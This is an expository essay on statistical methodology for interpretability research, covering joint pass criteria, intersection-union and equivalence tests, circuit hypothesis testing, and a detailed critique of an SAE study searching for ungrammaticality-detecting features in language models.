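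For a language model, the traits could be the grammatical number of the subject and that of the distractor, and the methods could be a probe and an interchange intervention. Both methods should give consistent results for a subject-number direction, and neither result should depend on the distractor's number. Agreement between two probes would be much weaker evidence, since both might be detecting a final "-s".

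A set of criteria is a severe test in Mayo's sense only if each plausible rival would nearly always fail at least one of them. A test with ten criteria isn't severe if a general fluency unit can pass all ten.

### What several passes are worth

Suppose the claim has a probability of 0.10 before any testing, and a criterion passes 90% of the time if the claim is true and 50% of the time if it is false. One pass changes the odds to

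$$\frac{0.10}{0.90}\times\frac{0.9}{0.5} = 0.20$$

which is a probability of 0.20/1.20, or about 0.17. If three such criteria pass, and their results are independent both when the claim is true and when it is false, the odds are

$$\frac{0.10}{0.90}\times\left(\frac{0.9}{0.5}\right)^3 = 0.648$$

and the probability is 0.39. The claim is still more likely false than true, and a fourth pass would be needed to take it above one half.

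A real feature passes all three criteria 72.9% of the time (0.9³), and a false claim passes all three 12.5% of the time (0.5³). Failing at least one criterion therefore multiplies the odds that the feature is real by 0.271/0.875, which lowers the probability from 0.10 to 0.03.

How much the extra passes add depends on how independent the criteria are. If the three criteria always pass or fail together, the second and third results add no information, and the probability stays at 0.17 after three passes. This can happen when researchers compute two criteria from the same numbers. For example, if an edit doesn't change the probability of grammatical sentences, "ungrammatical sentences become more probable" and "the gap between the two narrows" are the same result.

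Dependence between criteria can also make a joint pass stronger evidence. Suppose that whenever the claim is false, one of three equally likely rival explanations is true, and that each rival passes two of the criteria 90% of the time but a different third one 10% of the time. Each criterion is weak evidence on its own, since false claims pass it 63% of the time. But each rival passes all three only 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 8.1% of the time, compared with 72.9% for a true claim. A joint pass therefore multiplies the claim's odds by 0.729/0.081 = 9, raising them from 1:9 to even.

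| How the criteria behave | Probability after one pass | Probability after three passes |
|---|---|---|
| They pass independently | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| They always pass or fail together | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Each rival usually fails a different one | 0.14 | 0.50 |
| The same, but a tenth of false claims involve an overlooked rival that passes like a real feature | 0.13 | 0.36 |

The last row is probably the most realistic, because nobody can list every rival, and even a fairly uncommon one that passes every criterion removes much of the gain.

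### Why the joint test needs no correction

Each criterion also needs a statistical test, because a result on a few hundred sentences might be luck. Researchers who run several tests usually make each one stricter, since running more tests makes it more likely that at least one is passed by luck, but this isn't necessary for a joint test, which requires passing every criterion.

In *Multiparameter Hypothesis Testing and Acceptance Sampling* (1980), a technical report that became a journal article in 1982, Berger explained why passing several criteria together is stronger evidence. His example was upholstery fabric, which had to meet nine standards for properties such as strength, colourfastness and fire resistance. His rule was to test each property separately at level $\alpha$ and accept the fabric only if it passed every test. Here $\alpha$, usually 5%, is the chance that fabric passes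 a test by luck when it doesn't meet that standard.

The proof is short. If the fabric is unacceptable, it fails to meet at least one standard, say standard $k$. It can't pass every test without passing test $k$, so

$$P(\text{pass all}) \le P(\text{pass test } k) \le \alpha$$

The argument doesn't assume that the tests are independent, which is useful because tests of a feature's criteria usually share the same sentences and the same edit. Statisticians call requiring every test to pass an *intersection-union test*. *Power Under Multiplicity Project (PUMP)* (2021) explains the name: the null hypothesis is a union (at least one criterion is unmet), and the alternative is an intersection (all criteria are met).

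The actual rate is often far below $\alpha$. If a candidate fails to meet two criteria and the tests are independent, its probability of passing both is only $\alpha^2$, or 0.25% when $\alpha$ is 5%. But Berger also showed that the rate can get arbitrarily close to $\alpha$ when a product narrowly misses one standard and meets the others so comfortably that it almost always passes their tests. So the hardest candidate to reject is one with a single slight weakness, such as a fluency unit that barely affects grammatical sentences.

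The guarantee is only that a candidate that doesn't truly meet all the criteria will rarely pass by luck. This is narrower than the false-pass rate discussed earlier, which counts every pass without the feature, including passes by rivals that do meet all the criteria. Testing more sentences only makes those rivals more certain to pass.

### The cost in missed features

Requiring every criterion to pass makes it easier to miss a real feature. The *power* of a test is its chance of detecting an effect that exists. If three criteria each have 80% power and are independent, a real feature passes all of them only 0.8³ = 51% of the time. If they aren't independent, the figure can be anywhere from 40% to 80%. It is 80% if all three criteria always miss the feature together, and 40% if no two ever do, because their 20% chances of missing it then add up to 60%.

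Clinical trials have the same difficulty. *Sample Size Estimation using a Latent Variable Model* (2019) notes that a trial needs more patients if the treatment has to work on every outcome than if it has to work on at least one. For an 80% chance of passing three independent criteria together, each criterion needs about 93% power. With simple one-sided tests at the 5% level, raising the power for each criterion from 80% to 93% takes roughly 56% more sentences.

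Researchers can easily generate more sentences from templates to test a grammatical feature. But a thousand sentences from one template may share the same quirk, so adding more can make the statistics look better without making the evidence much more general.

### Choosing the best of several layers

Researchers often run a test at several layers and report the layer with the best result. This does need a correction, because the claim now passes if *any* layer passes. With four independent layers and a 5% chance of a false pass at each, the chance of at least one is

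$$1 - 0.95^4 = 0.185$$

or 18.5%. Berger describes the difference in a guest post, *Roger Berger on Stephen Senn’s “Blood Simple” with a response by Senn* (Berger and Senn, 2014). Combining tests in this second way gives a *union-intersection test*, and each individual test then has to be stricter than the level wanted overall.

Neighbouring layers have similar activations, so their results are rarely independent, and the actual false-positive rate may be below 18.5%. It can't exceed 20%, the sum of the four layers' individual rates. The Bonferroni correction relies on this limit and divides the significance level by the number of layers, which here gives 1.25% for each.

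Suppose a study tests three criteria at each of four layers. Requiring all three to pass within a layer needs no correction, but accepting a success at any of the four layers does. Each criterion therefore needs a significance level of 5%/4 rather than 5%/12. All three passes must come from the same layer, because if one criterion passes only at layer 3 and another only at layer 9, no single candidate has met both. Researchers can avoid the correction by choosing the layer on one set of sentences and running the test on another.

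### Showing that an edit changes nothing

If a feature is specific, removing it should not affect other sentences. Failing to find a significant difference in those sentences does not establish this, because the experiment may have been too small to detect one. Wellek and Blettner warn in *Establishing equivalence or non-inferiority in clinical trials* that a negative result in an ordinary two-sided test is not enough to prove equivalence.

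Suppose an edit raises the log-likelihood of grammatical sentences by 0.04 nats on average, and the researcher has decided beforehand that changes of less than 0.05 nats, about 5% in probability, are too small to matter. The table shows what two experiments of different sizes might find:

| Sentences | Standard error | 90% confidence interval | Significant difference? | Within 0.05 nats? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
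| 20 | 0.05 | −0.05 to 0.13 | no | not established |
| 2,000 | 0.005 | 0.032 to 0.048 | yes | established |

The usual test would pass the small experiment, which can't rule out a change of 0.13 nats, and fail the large one, which shows that the change is negligible. An *equivalence test* gives the sensible answers. Its null hypothesis is that the average change $\mu$ is at least as large as the margin $\delta$ in one direction or the other, and it passes only if the data reject both possibilities:

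$$\mu \le -\delta \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mu \ge \delta$$

This is itself a joint test with two criteria, so each criterion can be tested at the full 5% level. In this simple case, the joint test amounts to checking that the 90% confidence interval lies inside the margin. Berger and Hsu warn against treating this correspondence as a general rule in *Bioequivalence trials, intersection-union tests* (1996).

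Berger's guarantee also fails if a criterion is that a difference be non-significant. If an experiment has only a 30% chance of detecting a harmful side effect, an edit with that side effect meets the criterion 70% of the time and may pass the joint test nearly as often. Lowering the significance level to correct for testing many layers makes this worse, because larger differences then count as no difference.

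The margin has to be small compared with the effect the claim predicts. A limit of 0.05 nats for grammatical sentences is too loose if ungrammatical ones change by only 0.06. The size of the change in individual sentences also needs a limit, because an edit that raises half the grammatical sentences by one nat and lowers the other half by one nat has an average effect of zero.

### Strict conjunction or an average

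Researchers could instead combine the criteria into one score, but then a high score on one criterion can make up for a low score on another. Suppose one candidate scores 1.0, 1.0 and 0.4 on three criteria, and another scores 0.8 on all three. Both average 0.8, although the 0.4 may mean that the first candidate is a fluency unit. A harmonic mean, which Canby and colleagues use to combine completeness and intervention selectivity, lowers the first candidate's score to 0.67 but still lets high scores offset low ones. When a criterion is meant to rule out a rival explanation, a high score on a different criterion doesn't rule it out.

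Averages are better when several results are noisy measurements of the same thing. With three probes for number, each trained on different sentences, it is better to average the scores, since requiring all three to clear a threshold would reject real features because of noise. An average is also more useful for ranking methods, which doesn't require a yes-or-no answer. Requiring every criterion to pass treats scores of 0.49 and 0.51 as opposite results if the threshold is 0.50, and the overall verdict doesn't show which criterion failed, so the individual scores are worth reporting too.

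### Three criteria for circuits

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, applied several criteria to circuits. A circuit here is a subset of the connections between a model's attention heads and MLP layers that supposedly carries out some task. To run the circuit alone, they usually fill in the missing connections with activations from an altered text. They tested three properties:

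- *Equivalence*: the circuit and the full model should outperform each other about equally often, with a tolerance of 10 percentage points around 50%.
- *Independence*: once the circuit is gone, the score of the remaining model should be statistically unrelated to the full model's score.
- *Minimality*: every connection in the circuit should matter. Shi and colleagues added random paths to the circuit and compared the effect of removing a real connection with the effect of removing one of the added ones.

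They tried six circuits. Two came from small models that researchers had compiled from known programs, so the correct circuits were known. Researchers had found the other four in trained models. One continues a repeated sequence ("induction"), one completes the documentation of Python functions, one names the recipient in sentences like the one about Juana and Kristi, and one predicts a year later than the one in the text.

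| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two compiled circuits | pass | pass | pass |
| Induction | fail | pass | pass |
| Python documentation | fail | fail | pass |
| Recipient | fail | fail | fail |
| Later year | fail | fail | fail |

None of the four discovered circuits passes all the criteria. They fell far short on equivalence, beating the full model on only 3% to 24% of inputs. But the recipient and later-year circuits matched the model's behaviour significantly better than random circuits with 90% of the model's connections. Failing the combined test is therefore evidence against the claim that these circuits are complete and free of surplus parts, but it doesn't show that they are unrelated to their tasks.

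The passes are harder to trust than the failures. In all three tests, the null hypothesis is the result the researchers hope for, so a circuit passes when the data fail to reject it. Non-significant differences have the same problem, and Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't study how often the equivalence and independence tests miss a real departure. The induction circuit passed the independence test with a p-value of 0.669, but its dataset has only 40 sequences. The minimality test has a similar weakness, because the Bonferroni correction for many connections makes it harder to show that any one of them is unnecessary. The paper is also inconsistent about the Python circuit, which passes minimality in the main text but not in the appendix.

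One of their results is a good reason not to rely on a single criterion. For the recipient and later-year tasks, removing the circuit did more damage than replacing every connection in the model with activations from altered texts. The effect disappeared when they set activations to zero instead. Someone who had measured only the damage from removing the circuit could have mistaken a side effect of the replacement method for proof that the circuit was important.

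### Four criteria for a complete explanation

Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2024), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, set a stricter standard for explanations of an entire model. They divide the model into steps and the explanation into the same number of steps. One function translates activations into readable values, much as a probe does, and another translates the values back into activations. An explanation then has to meet four criteria, which they call axioms:

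| | Each step separately | All steps up to a given point |
|---|---|---|
| The explanation predicts the model's internal values | component equivalence | prefix equivalence |
| The model's output survives when the explanation replaces those steps | component replaceability | prefix replaceability |

The explanation has an error of $\varepsilon$ only if all four criteria hold with an error rate of at most $\varepsilon$ at every step, so the highest error rate determines the overall rating. Palumbo and colleagues also avoid the problem with non-significant differences by reporting each error rate as an upper 95% confidence limit, so a small sample counts against the explanation. Even a perfect match on their test formulas gave a limit of 0.0000374 instead of zero.

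Their main case was a small transformer that decides whether a logical formula can be true, such as "($x_0$ or $x_1$) and ($x_1$ or not $x_2$)". It was right 99.76% of the time. According to their explanation, the model splits the formula into clauses, uses 34 neurons to check it against different combinations of true and false values for the variables, and answers yes if any of these neurons is active enough.

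They compared two descriptions of the neurons. In the simpler one, each neuron responds if any combination in a certain set makes the formula true. The other uses small decision trees, which let some combinations reduce a neuron's activity.

| Error rate at the neurons | Simpler description | Decision trees |
|---|---|---|
| Internal values differ | 0.309 | 0.182 |
| Output changes after replacement | 0.0029 | 0.0128 |

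A researcher who looked only at the output would have preferred the simpler description, which clearly describes what the neurons do less well. Requiring both criteria reverses the choice, although an error rate of 0.182 does not indicate a close match either.

The low error rates for the output also depend on amplifying the neurons' activations. The explanation counts a neuron as active above 0.5, but the replacement sets active neurons to 2, a level they don't consistently reach in ordinary use. Without this amplification, the replacement changed the output for up to 25% of formulas with the decision trees and up to 13.5% with the simpler description. So the replacement criterion partly measures how well the model responds to unusually strong activations.

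The criteria for sequences of steps detect errors that accumulate. To demonstrate this, Palumbo and colleagues corrupted the first step of the explanation so that each clause had a 1% chance of being replaced with a random one. With ten clauses per formula, this affected nearly a tenth of the formulas. The separate tests of the later steps gave the same results as before because they start from the model's own correct values. But in the tests of the whole sequence, the error rate for the final answer rose from 0.0128 to 0.0315.

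The same could happen with an explanation of subject-verb agreement in which the model finds the subject, carries its number forward and then chooses the verb. If each step describes the model correctly 95% of the time, the whole sequence could be wrong up to 15% of the time. The error rate could be lower because a later step sometimes hides an earlier mistake. In the logic model, the decision trees mispredicted the neurons far more often than the final answer, because one active neuron is enough for a yes and it often doesn't matter which one.

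## A three-part test for detectors of ungrammatical sentences

In May 2026, Hardy and Padó tested whether language models contain features that respond to ungrammatical sentences and make them less probable. They started from Hu and colleagues' account, in which a sentence's probability depends on its message and on whether the speaker expresses it grammatically. They asked whether some part of a model plays the role of that second variable. They used sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to find candidate features, removed those features, and counted a grammatical phenomenon as confirmed only if the results met three criteria.

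### Finding and removing the candidates

The study covers six models, although Hardy and Padó write that there are five. The models are GPT-2 small, Gemma-3 with 270 million, 1 billion and 4 billion parameters, and Qwen3.5 with 2 billion and 9 billion. For each model, they used existing SAEs at four layers, roughly 25%, 50%, 65% and 85% of the way through. The sentences came from BLiMP's minimal pairs, sorted into 13 phenomena. Hardy and Padó used 80% of the pairs to choose settings, such as how many features to remove, and kept 20% for testing.

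To find candidates, they gave each SAE feature $j$ a sensitivity score:

$$\Phi_j = \frac{1}{N\,T}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(z^{\text{bad}}_{i,t,j} - z^{\text{good}}_{i,t,j}\right)$$

Here $z_{i,t,j}$ is the feature's activation at token $t$ of pair $i$, and the sum covers $N$ pairs of $T$ tokens each. A positive score means the feature is more active on ungrammatical sentences. The features with the highest scores became the candidates, and the detailed results for GPT-2 use the top 15.

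They then ran every sentence through the model three times at each layer. In the baseline run, they inserted the SAE but changed nothing else. In the targeted run, they also set the candidates to zero, and in the control run, they set the same number of randomly chosen features to zero. Including the SAE in the baseline is a good precaution because its reconstruction errors then affect all three runs and can't by themselves explain a difference between them.

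### The three criteria

Let $\Delta_{\text{bad}}$ be the average change in log-likelihood that an ablation causes in ungrammatical sentences, and $\Delta_{\text{good}}$ the average change in grammatical ones. Let $\text{gap}'$ be the average log-likelihood of the ungrammatical sentences minus that of the grammatical ones, *after* the ablation. The criteria are:

| Criterion | Required average | Compared with the random control |
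|---|---|---|
| F1: the ablation makes ungrammatical sentences more probable | $\Delta_{\text{bad}}$ above 0 | significantly higher |
| F2: grammatical sentences stay stable | $\Delta_{\text{good}}$ between −0.05 and 0.05 nats | not significantly different |
| F3: the ablation favours ungrammatical sentences | $\text{gap}'$ above 0 | significantly higher |

F2 should rule out features that track fluency in general, and F3 should rule out edits that affect all sentences equally. Hardy and Padó would have preferred a limit of 0.01 nats for F2 but allowed 0.05 because ablation itself adds noise.

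They compared the targeted and control runs with the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the paired differences by size and checks whether they tend to go in one direction. Their significance level was 0.00025 (0.001 divided by the four layers). At this level, candidates that truly fail F1 or F3 should produce fewer than 0.1 joint passes by chance across all 78 combinations of model and phenomenon. The strict level doesn't protect against chance passes on F2, which requires finding no significant difference, because it makes that result easier to get.

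### Results across the six models

The table shows how many of the 13 phenomena met each criterion, including its statistical condition, in at least one layer. For combinations of criteria, a phenomenon counted only if it met all of them in the same layer.

| Criteria met | GPT-2 | Gemma-3 270M | Gemma-3 1B | Gemma-3 4B | Qwen3.5 2B | Qwen3.5 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 9 | 13 | 13 | 8 | 10 | 6 |
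| F2 | 6 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| F3 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| F1 and F2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| F1 and F3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| F2 and F3 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All three | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

F1 passed in 59 of the 78 combinations, F2 in 12 and F3 in 15. All three passed together for only one phenomenon, in GPT-2. Without the significance tests, there are four joint passes, two in GPT-2 and one in each Qwen model. Hardy and Padó conclude that the models contain information about violations but that it isn't cleanly separable from what else they represent about a sentence.

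If some candidates were real detectors, meeting one criterion should have made them more likely to meet the others, but there is no sign of this. If the criteria were unrelated, the counts for each model would imply about two cases in which all three were met, or somewhat fewer because they must be met in the same layer.

The six models aren't directly comparable, because the Gemma SAEs have a different design from the others. Without a significance requirement, F3 passed for only one phenomenon in each Gemma model, but for 8 to 10 in GPT-2 and the Qwen models. This difference could come from the SAEs as easily as from the language models.

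### Subject-verb agreement in GPT-2

For pairs such as "These casseroles disgust/\*disgusts Kayla", removing the 15 candidate features from GPT-2's layer 10 raised the log-likelihood of ungrammatical sentences by 0.263 nats. Removing random features lowered it by 0.021 nats. The difference was significant, so F1 passed. On its own, this result looks like evidence of a detector that penalises the wrong verb.

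But the same ablation also raised the log-likelihood of grammatical sentences by 0.229 nats, compared with 0.263 for ungrammatical ones. Ungrammatical sentences became about 30% more likely and grammatical ones about 26% more likely. The selective effect is the difference, about 0.03 nats, so nearly nine tenths of the apparent effect on ungrammatical sentences is not specific to them. F2 therefore failed by a wide margin. F3 also failed, because the grammatical sentences were still more probable on average after the ablation, though the gap shrank from 0.15 to 0.12 nats.

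Oddly, removing features from the trained model made correct sentences more probable in 9 of the 13 phenomena. Hardy and Padó think the features often encode general fluency. The ablation may instead make the model's predictions less confident. BLiMP's templates produce unusual sentences, such as ones about casseroles that disgust Kayla, and spreading probability more evenly across words would raise the log-likelihood of both sentences in a pair. Running the same ablation on ordinary text would help separate the two explanations, because less confident predictions should make ordinary text less probable.

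A study without a stability criterion can reach a much more positive result from a similar contrast. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) looked for the units (individual entries of the activations) that differed most between BLiMP's grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. In each of seven models, they set the top 1% of units across all layers to zero. Accuracy on new pairs fell by 7.61 percentage points on average, compared with 1.68 for random units. The drop ranged from 0.76 points in the DeepSeek model to 20.91 in the Gemma model.

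Accuracy depends on which sentence in a pair is more probable, so it would not have changed if both had become more probable by the same amount. The drop is evidence of a selective effect, but it doesn't show which sentence changed. Removing a unit that helps the model predict "disgust" would lower accuracy, and so would removing one that makes "disgusts" less probable. Kryvosheieva and colleagues also found that the units were not purely grammatical. The units for different types of agreement overlapped by 15% to 23%. They also overlapped by 13% with units that responded when the researchers swapped nouns or verbs in sentences that stayed grammatical.

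Neither study found a universal detector. Hardy and Padó found no feature that all the phenomena consistently shared, and Kryvosheieva and colleagues found no unit in the top 1% for all 67 of BLiMP's datasets. The most widely shared unit, in Gemma, was in the top 1% for 52 of them.

### The gap that existed before the ablation

F3 is meant to test whether the ablation favours ungrammatical sentences, but it requires a positive gap after the ablation, not a positive *change* in the gap. If $\text{gap}$ is the difference in the baseline run, then

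$$\text{gap}' = \text{gap} + (\Delta_{\text{bad}} - \Delta_{\text{good}})$$

A phenomenon can therefore meet the requirement because the ungrammatical sentences were already more probable. The comparison with the random control doesn't have this fault, because the original gap is the same in both runs and cancels out:

$$\text{gap}' - \text{gap}'_{\text{ctrl}} = (\Delta_{\text{bad}} - \Delta_{\text{good}}) - (\Delta^{\text{ctrl}}_{\text{bad}} - \Delta^{\text{ctrl}}_{\text{good}})$$

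The right-hand side is a *difference-in-differences*. It is how much more the targeted ablation helped ungrammatical sentences than grammatical ones, minus the same quantity for random features. The next table ranks the phenomena by this measure, recomputed from Hardy and Padó's printed averages for GPT-2. The gaps are in nats, and a positive gap means the ungrammatical sentences are more probable. Most of the examples are from Warstadt and colleagues.

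| Phenomenon | Ungrammatical example | Gap before | Gap after | F3 ticked | Difference-in-differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filler-gap dependencies | \*Brett knew that many waiters find. | −0.08 | +0.31 | yes | 0.38 |
| Quantifiers | \*No boy knew at most six guys. | +0.22 | +0.53 | yes | 0.31 |
| Verbs' restrictions on meaning | \*The picture respected Kayla. | +0.77 | +0.98 | yes | 0.22 |
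| Determiner-noun agreement | \*Rachelle had bought that chairs. | −0.66 | −0.52 | no | 0.13 |
| Control and raising | \*There was unable to be a fish escaping. | +3.07 | +3.18 | yes | 0.10 |
| Ellipsis | \*Anne's doctor cleans one book and Stacey cleans a few important. | −3.44 | −3.36 | no | 0.08 |
| Negative polarity items | \*The truck has ever tipped over. | +3.82 | +3.90 | yes | 0.08 |
| Irregular forms | \*Aaron broken the unicycle. | +0.69 | +0.75 | yes | 0.06 |
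| Anaphor agreement | \*Many girls insulted herself. | −3.82 | −3.77 | no | 0.04 |
| Subject-verb agreement | \*These casseroles disgusts Kayla. | −0.15 | −0.12 | no | 0.03 |
| Binding | \*Carlos said that Lori helped himself. | unclear | −1.04 | no | 0.01 |
| Argument structure | \*Rose wasn't boasting Mark. | +0.12 | +0.13 | yes | 0.01 |
| Islands | \*Which is John fixing bikes? | +0.07 | 0.00 | yes | −0.05 |

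Hardy and Padó mark F3 as met for eight phenomena, but in seven of them the gap was already positive before the ablation. The ablation turned a negative gap positive only for filler-gap dependencies. For negative polarity items, the ungrammatical sentences were already more probable by 3.82 nats, and the ablation added 0.08. A real detector could easily fail F3 for anaphor agreement, where the grammatical sentences were more probable by 3.82 nats and the ablation would have had to multiply the relative probability of the ungrammatical ones by about 45.

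The ticks also don't reflect the statistical half of the criterion. Islands get a tick because the gap after ablation is +0.004, although it was +0.056 after removing random features. Removing the candidates for islands therefore slightly favoured the *grammatical* sentences. It also made both kinds much less probable, by 0.80 nats for the ungrammatical sentences and 0.73 for the grammatical ones.

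The figures for binding are inconsistent. The original gap works out to −1.05 nats from the targeted run but +0.06 from the control run. The error is probably in the gap printed for the targeted run, which is marked as significantly higher than the control even though its average is more than a nat lower. A value of about +0.07 would fit the other columns, and F3 would then have passed.

The original gaps are suspicious as well. Warstadt and colleagues found that a larger GPT-2 preferred the grammatical sentence in 78.9% of the pairs with negative polarity items, and that model size made little difference within the GPT-2 family. If GPT-2 small does about as well, the remaining fifth of the pairs would have to favour the ungrammatical sentence by at least 18 nats on average, a probability ratio of tens of millions, to produce a mean gap of 3.82. Hu and colleagues warn that the pairs researchers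 construct are not always minimal, but differences in wording could hardly explain a lead this large. The study may therefore have computed or reported the gaps incorrectly. The difference-in-differences doesn't depend on the original gap, although an error in the underlying log-likelihoods could still affect it.

This measure gives somewhat better evidence for selective effects than the ticks do. Seven phenomena have a significantly larger gap than in the control run: the top five in the table, plus irregular forms and binding. These include determiner-noun agreement, even though it failed F3, but not subject-verb agreement.

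The ranking loosely matches a result from other models and a different method. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* replaced the activations of individual components in Pythia and Gemma models with those from a contrasting sentence. A few attention heads in the early to middle layers mattered across all seven filler-gap constructions tested. For negative polarity items, the important components varied by construction, perhaps because the rule depends on meaning as well as structure. A set of 15 features might well capture more of a localised mechanism than of a scattered one. However, those heads help the model predict the right continuation, which it can do without detecting errors.

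### Stability and significance

F3's flaw alone can't explain the negative result, because F2 failed for all 13 phenomena in the detailed results for GPT-2. Six phenomena exceeded the limit of 0.05 nats and differed significantly from the control, and four exceeded the limit without a significant difference. The other three (determiner-noun agreement, argument structure and irregular forms) failed only because they differed significantly from the control.

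Irregular forms show a problem with the significance requirement. Removing the candidate features disturbed grammatical sentences less than removing random features did, raising their log-likelihood by 0.016 nats rather than 0.029, but F2 still failed. Filler-gap dependencies show the opposite problem, because the changes were 0.204 and 0.037 nats but the difference was not significant. The Wilcoxon test uses ranks, so a few sentences with very large changes can raise the average without making the test significant.

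An equivalence test, which requires evidence that a change is small, would be more suitable. It could ask whether the targeted ablation affects grammatical sentences within 0.05 nats of what random features do. On the printed averages, three phenomena would be inside that margin:

| Phenomenon | Effect on ungrammatical sentences, beyond control | Effect on grammatical sentences, beyond control |
|---|---|---|
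| Determiner-noun agreement | +0.160 | +0.028 |
| Control and raising | +0.089 | −0.015 |
| Irregular forms | +0.051 | −0.013 |

These results are the closest to what a detector should produce, and the first two also have significant effects on ungrammatical sentences. Whether they would pass depends on confidence intervals that Hardy and Padó don't report. A margin of 0.05 is generous when the effect on ungrammatical sentences is only 0.089. Because this version of the criterion was set after the results were known, it would need to be tested on new sentences before it could confirm anything.

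A feature could pass the full test just by responding to a particular word. In the example for control and raising, "unable" occurs only in the ungrammatical sentence, and none of the criteria requires the feature to stay inactive on correct sentences with that word, such as "Mark was unable to escape". This is less of a problem for determiner-noun agreement, because "chairs" is wrong after "that" but right after "those", and BLiMP includes pairs of both kinds.

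### The missing success and the choice of layer

The single joint pass in GPT-2 is hard to locate. Hardy and Padó never name the phenomenon, and no phenomenon in their detailed results meets F2. They attribute the differences in the counts to how they chose the layers for those results. But they chose the layer at which each phenomenon met the most criteria, so the results should have included the layer where one phenomenon met all three.

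There are at least two other possible explanations. They may have removed a different number of features, since they state 15 only for the detailed results. Or they may have applied F2 differently in the overall counts. The caption says the counts refer to a "significant Wilcoxon test", whereas F2 requires a non-significant one. If the caption is correct as written, the joint pass in GPT-2 would be a failure. Either way, the joint pass isn't reliable evidence that GPT-2 has a detector for any particular phenomenon.

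Choosing the layer with the most passes also makes the detailed results look better than those of a typical layer, unless the choice and the test use different sentences. This matters less for a negative conclusion, since the candidates failed even with that advantage, than for the claim about where the features are. Hardy and Padó write that the best layers are concentrated in the middle of the network. But eight of the 13 best layers are layer 10, the latest they tested in a 12-layer model, and the other five are layer 7.

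### Why the search may have found nothing

Hardy and Padó suggest three explanations for the negative result:

- The sensitivity score may fail to find the features that would meet F2 and F3.
- The SAEs may not have separate features for violations, because other features have absorbed them.
- The relevant features may be distributed over several layers.

The first explanation is quite plausible, because the score measures the *size* of a difference in activation, not how consistently it separates the two kinds of sentence. Suppose a general feature has an average activation of 3.0 on ungrammatical sentences and 2.9 on grammatical ones, giving it a score of 0.10. A real detector might never be active on grammatical sentences, but have an activation of 2 at one token out of ten in 40% of the ungrammatical ones. Its score would be 2 × 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.08, so the general feature would rank higher.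 Removing the general feature would affect grammatical sentences too. Dividing by the variation in activation, as many other feature searches do, would reduce this problem.

The score also favours features that are often active, while the random control draws from all features with a non-zero score. Most of those are probably less active than the targeted features, and removing a nearly inactive feature has almost no effect. Some of the difference between the targeted and control runs may therefore be due to how active the features are instead of how sensitive they are to errors. A fairer control would use random features that are as active as the targeted ones on grammatical sentences.

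To see whether removing 15 features at once had caused the failures of F2, Hardy and Padó also removed only the top one. F2 still mostly failed. They take this as a sign that the features are entangled, consistent with feature absorption. But the feature with the highest score may just be the most active general feature, as in the example above, so the result doesn't distinguish the second explanation from the first.

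The third explanation has some independent support. Hardy and Padó edited one layer at a time, so other layers could have supplied the missing information. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) shows how little a few features can matter when GPT-2 has to complete a sentence with the right name. Removing one SAE feature for a name lowered the model's preference for that name when it was correct and hardly affected other cases. But the model was still right on 98% of the prompts after 15 such features were removed together, so the features contributed to the model's preference without being necessary for the right answer.

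The search may also have found nothing because no such detector exists. A model can prefer the right verb by predicting it from the subject, without having a feature that marks the wrong one as an error. Hardy and Padó's results fit this explanation at least as well as the three they propose.

How strongly the results should count against detectors depends on how often the test would confirm a real one, which nobody has measured. If it would do so 90% of the time, failing to confirm a detector cuts the odds that it exists to about a tenth of their previous value, but if it would do so only 30% of the time, the odds fall by less than a third. An insensitive test produces negative findings whether or not the feature exists, so the study's limitations seem more serious because its main finding is negative, although Hardy and Padó write that this makes them not critical. Hardy and Padó could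 estimate the test's sensitivity by training a small model to contain a known error detector and running the whole procedure on it.

### How a readable direction can exist without a detector

Two months later, Li and Kim found that a single direction separates grammatical from ungrammatical sentences in 25 models, including GPT-2 small, and that in the larger models it works across many phenomena. Their contrast is closely related to the one Hardy and Padó used, and one can be written in terms of the other, so this result may not contradict Hardy and Padó's finding of no shared features.

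An SAE describes an activation as a constant plus a weighted sum of directions $d_j$. The average activation on ungrammatical sentences minus the average on grammatical ones is therefore approximately

$$\mu^{\text{bad}} - \mu^{\text{good}} \approx \sum_j \Phi_j\, d_j$$

if both averages cover the same layer and tokens and the SAE reconstructs the activations well. Li and Kim's direction is this kind of difference with the sign reversed, although they took it from the last layer and mostly from the final token. It includes a contribution from every feature. Hardy and Padó removed only the few with the largest positive scores.

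A direction can therefore be easy to read even if no single feature matters much. Suppose 300 features each move the activation by 0.01 along the direction when a sentence is ungrammatical. Together they move it by 3, which a probe might easily detect. Removing 15 of them leaves a shift of 2.85. The features needn't be the same for every phenomenon, as long as they push in roughly the same direction. Some of the shift may also come from features that are *less* active on ungrammatical sentences, which Hardy and Padó's search excluded.

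Wang and colleagues found evidence that the information is spread out. They trained probes for grammaticality on small sets of neurons from all the layers of a model. Even randomly chosen neurons carried some of the signal, although neurons selected for the task did better, especially when the sets were very small. About ten selected neurons were enough for a probe to work well, but that doesn't mean the model relies on those ten.

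The two studies also measure different things. Hardy and Padó tested whether removing features changes the probabilities of sentences, while Li and Kim tested whether the activations differ. Li and Kim note that grammatical information in the activations does not necessarily reach the output probabilities. Their evidence is that probes did better than probability on some of BLiMP's datasets and worse on others. This is suggestive, but a probe and a probability could rank sentences differently even if the model used the direction, because probability also depends on many other things.

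### An experiment that would connect the two studies

To test whether models use the readable direction, a researcher could remove it and apply improved versions of Hardy and Padó's criteria. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) provides a suitable template, though it concerns which language a model writes in rather than grammaticality. It ablates the language direction by setting the activation's value along it to the average instead of zero. It also pushes activations along the direction by a chosen multiple of the usual distance between two languages. As a control, it pushes them equally far in random directions, so that the size of the edit can't explain the effect.

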